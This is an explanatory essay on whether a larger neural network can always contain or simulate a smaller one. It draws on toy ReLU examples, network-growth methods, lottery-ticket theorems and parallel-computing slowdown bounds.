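# Can a larger brain always simulate a smaller one? What networks can represent and what they learn

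## The argument, the objection and the terms they need

A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Brains are networks of living cells (neurons) that connect at junctions (synapses). Artificial neural networks are mathematical models, loosely based on brains, that run on computers. Larger networks of both kinds tend to be more capable. One popular explanation, which relies almost entirely on logic, is that a larger network must be at least as capable as a smaller one because it could contain or imitate the smaller one and still have parts to spare. People also use this reasoning to rank animals by how much their welfare counts.

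The comments under a blog post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, include a short version of the argument and the main objection to it. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) released a reading of the post on 11 March 2025. Alexander starts from three correlations: animal species with more neurons in their cerebral cortex tend to be more intelligent, people with bigger brains have higher IQs on average, and AI models with more adjustable numbers inside them do better on benchmarks. He is puzzled by the mechanism. An IQ test may give a person one minute to complete a pattern of shapes, and it is not obvious why 150 billion neurons should do that better than 100 billion.

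One commenter found it fairly obvious that a larger brain can do more than a smaller one, because extra neurons add processing as well as storage. Someone could in principle wire a brain with twice the human number of neurons to simulate two people. The commenter's "hand wavey proof" was that larger brains can simulate smaller ones, so they must be at least as smart and able to solve everything a smaller brain solves in the same time. The commenter added that larger brains must also be smarter in some respects, because a brain of double the size could simulate two smaller brains interacting, or work on two problems at once that would each fill a smaller brain completely.

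Another commenter replied that the assumption is not trivially true. A brain with more neurons could contain the smaller brain "given the right neural connections", but an actual larger brain may not have those connections, and the ones it has may be less efficient. The commenter also said that adding processor cores sometimes makes a computation slower.

### Units, connections and training

The dispute turns on what connections contribute, and a very small artificial network is enough to show it. Each unit receives some numbers, multiplies each by the strength of the connection it arrived on, adds the results together with an offset of its own, and applies a fixed rule to the total. One common rule replaces a negative total with zero. A unit with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, strengths $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and offset $b$ then outputs

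$$\max(0,\; w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b).$$

A layer is a group of units that operate in parallel, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A network's width is the number of units in a layer, and its depth is the number of layers.

Suppose a network has two inputs, each either 0 or 1. Unit A outputs the sum of the inputs. Unit B outputs the sum minus 1, or zero if that is negative. A final unit adds A's output to −2 times B's output. The result is 0 if both inputs are 0, and 1 if only one input is 1. If both are 1, A outputs 2 and B outputs 1, so the result is 2 − 2 = 0. The network therefore detects whether exactly one input is 1. If the −2 is changed to −1, the result for two 1s becomes 2 − 1 = 1. With the same units and connections, the network now computes a different function, detecting whether *at least* one input is 1.

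Training is the search for good strengths. The trainer shows the network examples, measures the error (how far its outputs are from the right answers) and adjusts the strengths to reduce it. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the strengths in the direction that most reduces the error. Suppose the task is to detect exactly one 1, the multiplier on B starts at −1, and training may adjust only this number. If the error is half the squared gap between the output and the right answer, and each step is half the slope of the error, the multiplier goes from −1 to −1.5, −1.75 and −1.875, approaching −2.

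Brains are messier because their connections form loops, and growth and experience change which connections exist and how strong they are. But brains also depend on their connections. Stephen Wolfram notes in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025) that artificial networks hold their memory in connection strengths and that brains presumably do too.

### Where "could" becomes "does"

Set out in steps, the proof runs roughly as follows.

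1. The larger brain has more neurons and connections than the smaller one.
2. With the right connections, a brain of that size could do whatever the smaller brain does, in the same time.
3. So the larger brain can solve, in any given time, every problem that the smaller brain solves in that time.
4. A brain that can solve every problem another brain solves, in the same time, is at least as smart.
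5. So the larger brain is at least as smart as the smaller one.

The argument changes subject between steps 2 and 3. Step 2 is about what a brain of a certain size could do if somebody chose its connections for the purpose, while step 3 is about one particular brain with the connections it already has. By step 5, the conclusion is about what that brain does when it meets a problem.

The toy network provides a counterexample. We can take the version whose multiplier is −1 and add a third unit beside A and B with all its strengths at zero. The resulting network has more units and connections than the original one that detected exactly one 1, but it still gets the case of two 1s wrong. Some other strengths would make it get that case right, but adding the unit does not produce them.

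The philosopher David Lewis described this kind of mistake in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976). He argued that saying something can happen means it is compatible with certain facts, and that the context determines which ones. Unlike an ape, Lewis could speak Finnish relative to the facts about his larynx and nervous system, but not relative to a longer list that includes his never having learnt the language. Similarly, the larger brain can match the smaller one relative to its number of neurons, but perhaps not relative to both its number of neurons and its connections. The mistake is to establish the ability from the number of neurons alone and then assume it still holds when the connections are included.

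In *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"* (2026), Brian Garrett takes "compatible" in Lewis's account to mean logically compatible. He objects that the account then gets Lewis's own example wrong, because speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learnt it. This objection matters little for artificial networks, because the strengths and the input fix the output by arithmetic. It would be a contradiction for a network with a multiplier of −1 to give the answer that needs −2. For brains, "compatible" has to mean compatible with the laws of biology as well as those of logic.

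A larger brain with the wrong connections is more like a person who has never had a tennis lesson than a trained player who is miles from any court. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), the trained player keeps the general ability to serve and lacks only the specific ability, which takes a racquet and a ball. Someone might answer that the larger brain also has the ability to simulate a smaller one and lacks only the occasion to use it, but the player has already been trained, while the brain doesn't have the connections it needs. Aristotle drew a similar distinction between a person who counts as a knower only because human beings are the kind of thing that can know and a person who has learnt grammar.

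### Three claims

The proof therefore conflates three claims that need different evidence. Let $P(N, w, t)$ be the set of problems that a network $N$ solves within time $t$ when its connections are set to $w$. Let $S$ be the smaller network, with its actual setting $v$, and $L$ the larger one, with its actual setting $w_0$.

- The possibility claim: for some setting $w$, $P(S, v, t) \subseteq P(L, w, t)$. Some arrangement of the larger network's connections lets it solve everything the smaller one solves.
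- The actuality claim: $P(S, v, t) \subseteq P(L, w_0, t)$. The larger network does so as it stands.
- The learning claim: training or evolution, with feasible data and time, would bring the larger network to a setting at which it does so.

If either the actuality claim or the learning claim is true, the possibility claim is true, but the possibility claim can also be true when both of the others are false. A single problem that the smaller network solves and the larger one does not is enough to refute the actuality claim, even if the larger network has a far better average score.

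Well-known theorems about neural networks concern what a network can represent. A typical one, as stated in Michael Nielsen's textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, guarantees that for any function, however complicated, there is a network whose output comes close to it. Zhao (2026) defines expressibility formally in *Why Code, Why Now*. A yes-or-no task is expressible within a class of functions if some function in the class gives the right answer on every input, whether or not anybody could find that function from data. Zhao adds that expressibility is always relative to the class, because the class of all functions contains a right answer to everything, so the notion is uninformative there. The same caution applies to the phrase "given the right connections". If the larger brain may be rewired without limit, its ability to match the smaller one follows almost trivially, and we learn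 little from it about brains that have to grow.

A network can represent a function if some setting of its connection strengths computes it, and can learn the function if its training procedure reaches such a setting with feasible data and time. Marcus Hutter, in *Universality of Neural Networks*, points out that a network must be able to represent a function, at least approximately, before it can learn it. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) reports that when networks of one family cannot represent a function, training fails even on the training examples. The proof is therefore partly right, since a network can be too small for a task and adding units may make the task possible.

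A network may be able to represent a function that training does not find. *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026) proves that certain networks can express shapes with any chosen number of holes, but warns that gradient descent may not consistently find them. Parity, the question whether the number of 1s among some selection of inputs is odd, is a harder case. The toy example, detecting exactly one 1 among two inputs, is its smallest instance. The possibility claim is true for parity, because a network can compute it with a size that grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. The learning claim is false, at least for gradient descent. As Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues explain in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026), when the selection is unknown, the standard mathematical model of gradient descent cannot learn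 parities in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

The comment that gives the proof partly anticipates this. It distinguishes how bigger brains *can* be smarter from why they are, in some cases, more efficient at learning intelligent behaviour, and offers the proof only for the first question. On that reading, the proof defends the claim that bigger brains can be smarter, though "must be at least as smart" is a much stronger claim.

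The learning question needs a different answer, and Alexander's post includes one from a friend. A system with just enough components to represent a function has to find the one combination that works. A system with more than enough, which the friend calls "overcomplete", has many combinations that work and finds one sooner. This is a reason to expect larger networks to learn better, whether or not they contain smaller ones, and experiments can test it.

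### Containing, simulating and equalling

One commenter wrote that a larger brain can *simulate* a smaller one, and the other wrote that it could *contain* it. The difference matters for speed.

A larger network contains a smaller one if some of its own units and connections compute the smaller one's function. It produces the answer just as soon if its signals travel as fast and pass through no more stages. Simulation is a looser relation, in which one system reproduces another's behaviour step by step, possibly more slowly and with more parts. A person with pencil and paper can simulate the toy network by doing its sums, which takes perhaps half a minute. This occupies a great many neurons, but they need not include three that behave like the network's three units.

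A system can also equal another by solving the same problems in a different way. For example, a different network can also detect when exactly one input is 1. One unit subtracts the second input from the first, and another subtracts the first from the second. Each outputs zero if its result is negative, and the network adds the two outputs. It gives the same answer as the original on every input but goes through different intermediate steps.

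A larger brain is "at least as smart" as a smaller one even if the two are equally smart, so proving this does not show that the larger brain is smarter. Showing that a larger brain does not contain or simulate a smaller one removes a reason for thinking the larger brain at least as capable. It does not show that the larger brain is less capable, which would take evidence about what that brain can do.

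The proof depends on the words "in the same time" more than it seems to. Suppose the larger brain needs $k$ steps to simulate each step of the smaller one, and all steps take the same time. A problem that the smaller brain solves in time $t$ then takes the larger one $kt$. With $k = 10$, a one-second reaction takes ten seconds, which is too slow to be useful against a predator. Dropping the time limit does not help the proof either, because a small computer with unlimited time and external memory can simulate a large one. "Can simulate" would then hold in both directions and could not be used to rank them.

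Brains have limited time and memory. Wolfram observes that computation in general may need unbounded amounts of both, while a brain has a fixed number of neurons. Human working memory holds perhaps five to seven items, which he thinks is one reason people cannot generally run programs in their heads. A person can deliberately simulate three units with pencil and paper, but cannot simulate a mouse's brain this way in the time the mouse takes to decide where to run.

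### What "larger" measures

The proof starts from a brain with more neurons, but people compare brain sizes in at least four ways, which rank brains differently. Volume is the easiest to measure and the least informative, because neurons differ in size. *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* notes that crows and parrots pack many tiny neurons into tiny brains. Counting neurons is better, but their location also matters. Elephants have more neurons than humans in total but fewer in the cortex, according to Alexander's earlier post *Neurons And Intelligence*.

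A third measure of size is the number of synapses. Wolfram's round figures for a human are 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, or about a thousand connections per neuron. Artificial networks are usually measured by their number of parameters, which are all the strengths and offsets that training can adjust. Alexander treats "more neurons" and "more parameters" as related descriptions of an AI model, which they are, but a parameter is much more like a synapse than a neuron. Two successive layers of 1,000 units, with every unit in one connected to every unit in the other, have a million connections. Doubling the width of both layers gives four million, so the network has twice as many units but four times as many connections.

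Having more neurons or more connections in total is not enough for one network to contain another. A brain could have more neurons than another but fewer connections per neuron, and then it might have no neuron that could match a cell that needs input from ten thousand others. The larger network needs enough units, enough connections, and connections between the right units.

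## How a small network can be placed inside a larger one

Anyone who knows a small network's strengths, and is free to choose those of a larger one, can usually put the first inside the second with simple arithmetic. Take a network with one input, one output and two hidden units (units between the input and the output):

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+2).$$

The toy network uses ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces a negative total with zero. At $x = 3$, the first unit outputs 2 and the second outputs 5, so the network gives $2 \cdot 2 - 3 \cdot 5 = -11$.

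### Extra units, split units and extra layers

The easiest way to enlarge this network is to add a unit whose outgoing strength is zero. The new unit can compute anything, for example $\mathrm{ReLU}(7x+4)$, which is 25 at $x = 3$. The output is then $4 - 15 + 0 \cdot 25 = -11$, as before. The new unit also adds zero at every other input, so any number of such units can be added without changing the output. In a network with several layers, only a new unit's outgoing connections to the original units need zero strength, and its connections to other new units can have any strength.

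Another way is to copy a unit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks*, split one unit into two that both keep its incoming strengths. They divide its outgoing strength between the copies in shares $a$ and $1-a$. If the first unit's strength of 2 becomes 0.5 and 1.5, the output at $x = 3$ is $0.5 \cdot 2 + 1.5 \cdot 2 - 3 \cdot 5 = -11$. The shares can be any numbers that add up to one, so strengths of 5 and −3 would also work. Each split adds one unit to a layer of the modeller's choice, so repeated splits turn a network into any wider one of the same depth without changing its function. (They also carry over the points at which training stalls, which matters for learning.)

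A network can be made deeper without changing its output by adding a layer that passes its input on unchanged. This is easy with ReLU, because its outputs are never negative and applying it again leaves them unchanged. Suppose two more units follow the two hidden units, each with a connection of strength 1 from its own predecessor and 0 from the other. At $x = 3$ they output 2 and 5 again, and the result is still −11. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015) point out in *Net2Net* that some unit rules do not allow this. The logistic sigmoid, an older rule that squeezes every total into the range between 0 and 1, turns 2 into 0.88, and applying it again turns 0.88 into 0.71.

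Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a more convenient structure because each block adds its result to its input. A block whose result is zero therefore leaves its input unchanged. *Successive Capacity Growth* (2026) deepens an image-processing transformer this way, setting the final strengths in both parts of each new block to zero.

Two small networks of equal depth also fit side by side in one of double width, if every connection between the halves has strength zero. The toy network that detects exactly one 1 and its variant that detects at least one could share their inputs and give both answers at once. This corresponds to the blog commenter's large brain working on two problems that would each fill a small one. With nonzero connections between the halves, the larger network could also act as the commenter's pair of interacting brains. Doubling the width quadruples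 the connections between two layers, and the two small networks use only half of them.

Widening a network adds no stages between input and output, so it doesn't have to delay the answer, while each added layer is another stage, even if it only copies its input.

### Growing trained networks

Engineers use these constructions to avoid training every large network from scratch. Chen and colleagues first trained a narrow version of Inception, an image-recognition network, with about 30% of the usual number of parameters in most layers. They then widened it to the standard size by duplicating randomly chosen units and dividing the strength of each outgoing connection by the number of copies. The widened network initially performed as well as the small one. It learned faster than a network whose extra units had random strengths, and ended as accurate as a standard network trained from scratch.

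Chen and colleagues also had to make the copies useful. Two copies with equal outgoing strengths normally receive identical corrections at every training step, so they stay identical and the second adds nothing. Slight random changes to the copies' strengths let them become different, but the larger network then preserves the function only approximately.

Units with an outgoing strength of zero raise a similar problem. If such a unit is active on examples that the network gets wrong, gradient descent can change its outgoing strength, and then its incoming ones. But if all of a ReLU unit's strengths are zero, as in the idle third unit added to the toy network earlier, gradient descent leaves it idle however long training lasts. Changing only its outgoing strength has no effect because the unit outputs nothing, and changing only its incoming strengths has no effect because its outgoing strength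 is zero. The error therefore has zero slope with respect to each strength.

*Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) still uses the duplicating method, widening language models by copying units and dividing their outgoing strengths. But a small network seems to be useful as a starting point even if the larger one doesn't keep its function intact. In *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) multiply the inherited strengths by 0.4, fill the new places with zeros and add random noise to everything, which initially disrupts the small network's function. Even so, in language models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, this method led to faster learning and lower final error than training from scratch. It also beat the *Net2Net* method in models of up to 610 million parameters. The gain was most reliable when the number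 of parameters doubled. It shrank with longer training and disappeared beyond a certain growth factor.

Two large networks that contain the same small one may not learn equally well from then on. Unlu (2026), in *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth*, doubled the width of a language model with 8.5 million parameters that had been trained on simple stories. One version duplicated everything, while another kept the original in one half and left the other half dormant. Both started with the original's function. Over 128 further training steps with the examples in a fixed order, the version with the dormant half had the lower error. The duplicated version did better when Unlu shuffled the examples and randomly silenced some units during training. This was a small test, with at most two random starting points.

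Some growth methods are not designed to contain the smaller network exactly. *UpLoop* (2026) deepens a transformer by stacking copies of its trained layers, first repeating the whole stack and later tripling the middle block. A trained layer changes its input, so applying it twice generally gives a different function, and further training has to adapt the copies. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) studied growth in language models that use only some of their parts for each input. It found no severe loss of accuracy, even though the outputs could change. The loss tended to be smaller for added width than for added depth.

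With the exact methods, the larger network solves everything the smaller one solves, but only because an engineer copied the trained small network's connection strengths into it. A network trained from random strengths receives no such copy, and a growing rat's brain receives none from a mouse's. The guarantee also applies only at the moment the network is enlarged. Further training lowers the average error, but the network may lose the ability to solve a particular problem that the small one could solve.

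### Where the placement fails

The constructions rest on four conditions:

- The larger network has at least as many units in every layer.
- It has at least as many layers.
- Its units can compute what the smaller network's units compute.
- Its connections are free to take the required strengths, including zero.

The condition on width fails if the large network has a single narrow layer. Suppose a small network receives two numbers and outputs both unchanged. A large network has a million units in its first layer, one in its second and a million in its third, and no connection skips the second layer. Everything after that layer depends on a single number, $s$. If $s$ is the sum of the inputs, the pairs (1, 3) and (3, 1) both give 4, so the large network produces the same output for both.

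Other strengths only change which inputs the large network gets wrong. Consider the input pairs on a circle of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). At each point, subtract the value of $s$ at the opposite point from its value there. Half a turn around the circle swaps the two points, which reverses the sign of this difference. Since $s$ varies continuously, the difference must be zero somewhere on the way. The large network gives the same output at those two opposite points, although the right outputs are a distance of 2 apart. It is therefore wrong by at least 1 on one of them, however many units the other layers have.

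This argument holds only if the inputs vary continuously. If each input is either 0 or 1, the single unit can pass on $x_1 + 2x_2$, which has a different value for each of the four input combinations.

*Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* describes a training experiment in which a ReLU network had to add two whole numbers from 0 to 96 and give the remainder after division by 97. The layer after the input could pass on only $d$ numbers. With $d$ at 1 or 2, the network did no better than chance, even on its training examples. With $d$ at 4 or 8, it memorised those examples but failed on new ones. With $d$ at 16 or more, it learned the rule.

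The paper treats the narrowest networks as too limited to fit the data. But if the units have the usual offsets, one number is enough for this task. The narrow layer can pass on the sum $s$, and three ReLU units can then compute the remainder,

$$r = \mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 97\,[\mathrm{ReLU}(s-96) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-97)].$$

If each possible answer $c$ then gets the score $cr - c^2/2$, the right answer, $c = r$, scores highest. So the failure at $d = 1$ is better evidence about what training finds than about what a narrow network can represent.

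Depth matters as well. The function $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12)$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into another copy of the function doubles the number of straight pieces in the graph. Ten copies in a row use 20 units and produce 1,024 pieces. With a single hidden layer, each ReLU unit can add only one bend, so a network with 500 units produces at most 501 pieces. It therefore cannot compute the same function, even though it has 25 times as many units as the deep network and many more connections.

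The fourth condition fails in the toy task if the network's design rules forbid negative strengths. To detect exactly one 1, the output must drop from 1 to 0 when a second input switches on, but the output of a ReLU network without negative strengths can never fall when an input rises.

### Targets that no width can reach

*Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* also has a clean example of incompatible units. Its main model replaces ReLU with a rule that raises each unit's total to a fixed power $k$. The model uses complex numbers, but ordinary ones are enough to see the difficulty. With two inputs and $k = 2$, a unit with outgoing strength $v$ contributes

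$$v(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)^2 = vw_1^2x_1^2 + 2vw_1w_2x_1x_2 + vw_2^2x_2^2.$$

Even with a million such units, the network can only output a weighted sum of $x_1^2$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_2^2$, so it can never produce $x_1^3$.

The same restriction makes it possible to predict mathematically which tasks the model can learn. Kam and his co-authors tried 39 arithmetic tasks on remainders after division by 97, with five values of $k$ and three random starts for each combination. The outcome matched the prediction in 584 of 585 runs. All 510 runs predicted to be impossible failed, and the one run that failed unexpectedly succeeded with longer training. Every run used 128 hidden units, so the claim about other widths rests on a proof that the training error for an unreachable target has a minimum that does not depend on the number of units.

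A ReLU network with 256 hidden units fitted the training examples for all 39 tasks, including multiplication. A power-unit network would still fail at multiplication even with a million units. A wide power-unit network can contain a narrower one of the same kind, but size cannot make up for the wrong kind of unit. Input encoding also matters, because when training could choose how to encode the numbers, 38 of the tasks became learnable and only multiplication did not.

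### Universal approximation

The power rule is an exception to the universal approximation theorem, the best-known theorem about what networks can represent. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) gives a standard version, which it credits to Cybenko and to Hornik, Stinchcombe and White. If a network has one hidden layer and its units follow a continuous rule that is not a polynomial, then with enough units it can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region to within any error above zero. This is not true if the rule is a polynomial, as the power rule is.

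The universal approximation theorem starts with a function and a permitted error, then guarantees that some network, possibly an enormous one, approximates the function within that error. In containment, both networks are given at the start, so the theorem doesn't show that the larger can do whatever the smaller does, though people sometimes read it that way. For example, some network with one hidden layer can compute the graph with 1,024 pieces, but it needs more than a thousand units, so one with 500 cannot.

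The placement constructions are therefore stronger than universal approximation where their conditions hold. Zero-padding and splitting work without error for every wider network of the same depth and kind, and they also give the strengths. Universal approximation covers functions that no small network is known to compute, but it does not show whether a particular larger network is large enough. Landgrebe and Smith note that it also does not show whether training on a finite amount of data will find the right strengths.

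### Small networks inside random ones

A defender of the simulation argument might reply that a sufficiently large network already contains the small one without anybody arranging it, and there is evidence for a version of this. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) describes an experiment on Wide ResNet-50, a large image-recognition network, whose connection strengths were random. The experimenters deleted some of the connections, left the rest untrained, and found a subnetwork that matched ResNet-34, a smaller trained network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs.

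Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) proved in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that this is a general property of ReLU networks. If a target network's connection strengths stay within certain bounds, a random network that is twice as deep and sufficiently wide will, with high probability, contain a close approximation of it, which can be exposed just by deleting connections. In their proof, each strength in the target needs a random counterpart close to it, so the random network has to be very wide. For a target of width $d$ and depth $l$, and a permitted error of $\epsilon$, the required width grows roughly as $d^5l^2/\epsilon^2$.

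Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, reduced this enormously by letting several random connections add up to one target strength. Suppose the target is 0.37 and the random strengths are 0.81, −0.52, 0.13, 0.64 and −0.29. The closest single number is 0.13, which is off by 0.24. Keeping both 0.64 and −0.29 gives 0.35, which is off by only 0.02. Five numbers have 32 subsets and 20 numbers have more than a million, so a few extra connections improve the best match very quickly. The required width now grows as

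$$d\,\log\!\left(\frac{dl}{\min(\epsilon,\delta)}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, independently obtained a logarithmic result. Pensia and colleagues also proved that, for networks with two layers of connections, no method of deleting connections can do much better.

*A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale, 2026) extends these results to connection strengths drawn from a finite list, so they do not depend on infinitely precise numbers, which no physical network has. With strengths from a finite list, the subnetwork can sometimes match its target exactly.

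How large the random network must be depends on what gets deleted. In *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning*, Ferré, Giroire and colleagues (2026) studied deleting whole units while leaving the remaining units' connections in place. The number of units needed to imitate even a single ReLU unit with error $\epsilon$ then grows at least in proportion to $1/\epsilon$. Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies $1/\epsilon$ by 100 but only doubles $\log(1/\epsilon)$. A random network is therefore a good source of small networks only if individual connections can be selected.

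The theorems partly answer the objection, because the large network can be built without knowing the small one, and the same random network works for every target of the given dimensions. However, it contains useless networks as well as useful ones, and before any connections are deleted it may not behave like any of them. In the example with five strengths, the subset that approximates 0.37 is present from the start, but all five add up to 0.77. Deleting a connection means setting its strength to zero, so choosing which ones to delete is another way of giving the network the right connections.

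That choice can be hard to make. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no efficient procedure is guaranteed to find the best subnetwork for every distribution of inputs. The image-recognition experiment shows that good ones can sometimes be found, but its search method, edge-popup, requires choosing in advance what fraction of the connections to keep in each layer. *Double-Scoring* (2026) finds that edge-popup's performance depends sharply on this fraction and that no simple rule for choosing it emerges from repeated runs.

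The large network also has to be much larger than the target. For a target with ten layers of 1,000 units, and with $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.01, every second layer in the formal theorem of Pensia and colleagues is about 21 times as wide as the target's, if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1. The random network is also twice as deep, so it has about 41 times as many connections as the target. The commenter's brain of double the size would be far smaller than this. Computing the answer would also take twice as many stages, although Kumar and colleagues cite a later construction that needs only one extra layer, with some extra width.

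## What wiring and time limits do to a simulation

The constructions for placing a small network inside a large one assume that the large network has a connection wherever the small one needs it. Real systems often lack some of these connections, because a neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the other neurons in a large brain, and a processor in a parallel computer has only a few cables. If the large system lacks a direct link that the small one uses, the signal has to pass through other units, so the large system does not strictly contain the small one. The large system may still be able to simulate the small one, but the blog commenter's proof also requires it to do so in the same time.

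### Universal computation

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a machine that can do the work of any other computing machine, given a written description of that other machine. Ordinary computers can do the same until they run out of memory. This is why a phone can run games written for a 1980s console.

The simulating computer, or host, usually needs extra time to do this. For each step of the simulated computer, or guest, the host has to look up what the guest would do, carry it out with its own operations and store the result. The phone can still keep up with the console because the phone's processor is much faster. A large brain has no comparable speed advantage over a small one, because their neurons work at roughly the same speed.

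A host also loses time if fewer of its parts work at once than in the network it simulates. A single processor that simulates 1,000 units has to calculate their outputs one after another, so it needs at least 1,000 steps for what the units do in one. A host with 1,000 processors can divide the calculations among them, but the processors have to exchange the results over whatever links they have.

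### Detours and shared links

Computer scientists have studied this problem since at least the early 1980s, partly because programs written for one arrangement of processors often had to run on another. Koch, Leighton and colleagues (1997), in *Work-Preserving Emulations of Fixed-Connection Networks*, use three numbers to describe how a simulated network (the guest) is mapped onto the network that simulates it (the host). The load is the largest number of guest processors that any one host processor simulates. The dilation is the length of the longest host path that replaces a guest link, and the congestion is the largest number of these paths that share one host link. The host can simulate the guest with a slowdown at most proportional to the sum of the three.

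Suppose the host has eight processors in a line, and each link carries one message per step in each direction. In the guest, processor 1 is linked to 5, 2 to 6, 3 to 7 and 4 to 8, and each linked pair exchanges messages in one step. If each host processor simulates the guest processor with the same number, every message travels along four links, and all four messages going right cross the link between 4 and 5. The host therefore needs four steps for the exchange. With 1,000 processors in the same pattern, it needs 500 steps.

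The order 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, 7, 4, 8 suits this guest because it makes every pair neighbours. Other guests, such as binary trees, have no good order. In a binary tree, one processor has links to two below it, each of those has links to two more, and so on. A tree with 20 levels has 1,048,575 processors, and a message can travel between any two of them in at most 38 steps. A processor on a line has only 76 others within 38 links, and one in a three-dimensional grid, where each processor has links to its six nearest neighbours, has 76,152, so neither host can keep the whole tree that close together with one tree processor on each of its own. The host could put several tree processors on each of its own to bring them closer, but each host processor would then have more work to do per step.

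Koch and colleagues proved that a grid with $k$ dimensions cannot avoid a slowdown when it simulates a tree of $N$ processors. The slowdown grows at least in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{N}{(\log N)^k}\right)^{1/(k+1)}.$$

This formula does not depend on the size of the grid. Even a grid with a million times as many processors as the tree cannot keep up if the tree is large enough, because the extra processors are too far away to help. A larger system therefore cannot always simulate a smaller one in the same time. Brains differ from these grids because some of their connections run between distant regions, though long connections take up space and delay signals.

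Detours do not always make a simulation slow. Koch and colleagues also studied the butterfly, a layered network whose links jump one column, two columns, four columns and so on. If each butterfly processor stands in for only a few processors of a flat grid, some of the grid's links must become detours whose length grows with $\log N$. Koch and colleagues kept the slowdown below a fixed limit even as these detours lengthen, by having several butterfly processors do the same calculation so that none has to wait for another to send the result.

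### One wiring for every guest

The commenter's claim is about larger brains in general, so we can ask what one host needs to simulate every guest network of $n$ processors with a few links each. A programmer may give the host new instructions for each guest but may not move its links. Meyer auf der Heide (1981) proved in *Time-processor trade-offs for universal parallel computers* that such a host needs either more time or more processors than its guests. He also designed a host with a slowdown proportional to only $\log\log n$, but its number of processors grows as $n^2\log n$.

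A butterfly with just $n$ processors can simulate any of the guests with a slowdown of at most the order of $\log n$, according to NTUA's lecture slides *The Butterfly, Cube-Connected-Cycles and Benes Networks*. Koch and colleagues cite a later design by Meyer auf der Heide that keeps the slowdown constant with $n^{1+\epsilon}$ processors, where $\epsilon$ is any fixed number above zero.

The most informative result for the commenter's proof is a limit on all such designs. Meyer auf der Heide, Storch and Wanka (1997), in *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Size and Slowdown for Universal Parallel Networks*, proved that a host with $m$ processors and slowdown $s$ must satisfy

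$$m \cdot s \ge c\,n\log m$$

for some constant $c$. If the host is twice the size of its guests, then $m = 2n$ and the slowdown is at least $\tfrac{c}{2}\log(2n)$. Doubling the number of processors therefore doesn't get rid of the slowdown, which still grows as the networks do. To keep it constant, the host's size has to grow at least as fast as $n\log n$. The theorem leaves $c$ unspecified, so it does not give the slowdown for a brain or a computer of any particular size.

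A rough count makes the logarithm plausible. The number of ways to link $n$ processors, with three links each, grows roughly as $n^{1.5n}$. If each host processor has $q$ options at each step, then $m$ host processors have at most $q^{ms}$ combined options over $s$ steps. Giving every guest its own pattern of messages requires $q^{ms}$ to be at least about $n^{1.5n}$, so $ms$ must grow at least as fast as $n\log n$.

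The theorem is about hosts that can simulate every guest of a certain size. A defender of the commenter's proof could make the weaker claim that a particular large brain can simulate a particular small one. It could do so without delay if it happened to have the links the small brain needs, but that depends on the brains' wiring and not just their sizes. The lower bounds also apply only to step-by-step simulation. Koch and colleagues point out that a host may still reach the guest's results with a different algorithm.

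### Processor cores

The commenter who objected to the proof said that adding processor cores sometimes makes a computation slower, because the cores have to share information. Two formulas show when this happens. The first, Amdahl's law, leaves out the cost of sharing. Suppose a job takes one hour on one processor, and a fraction $s$ of it has to run in sequence ($s$ no longer means slowdown). Then $N$ processors need $s + (1-s)/N$ hours, so the speed-up is

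$$\frac{N}{1+s(N-1)}.$$

If 5% of the job has to run in sequence, the speed-up approaches 20 as the number of processors $N$ grows but never reaches it. Each added processor gives a smaller gain, but under this law none slows the job down.

Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, adds a cost for every pair of processors that have to exchange data:

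$$C(N) = \frac{N}{1 + s(N-1) + kN(N-1)}.$$

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of $N$, so for any $k$ above zero this overhead eventually outweighs the gain from dividing up the work. The speed-up peaks at $N = \sqrt{(1-s)/k}$. With $s = 0.05$ and $k = 0.001$, chosen only for illustration, the peak is at about 31 processors.

| Processors | Speed-up under Amdahl's law | Speed-up with coordination cost |
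|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 31 | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 0.95 |

In this example, 100 processors are slower than 10, and 1,000 are slower than one. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) notes that researchers other than Gunther have largely ignored the range beyond the peak. One reason may be that engineers have little use for machines that get slower with more processors.

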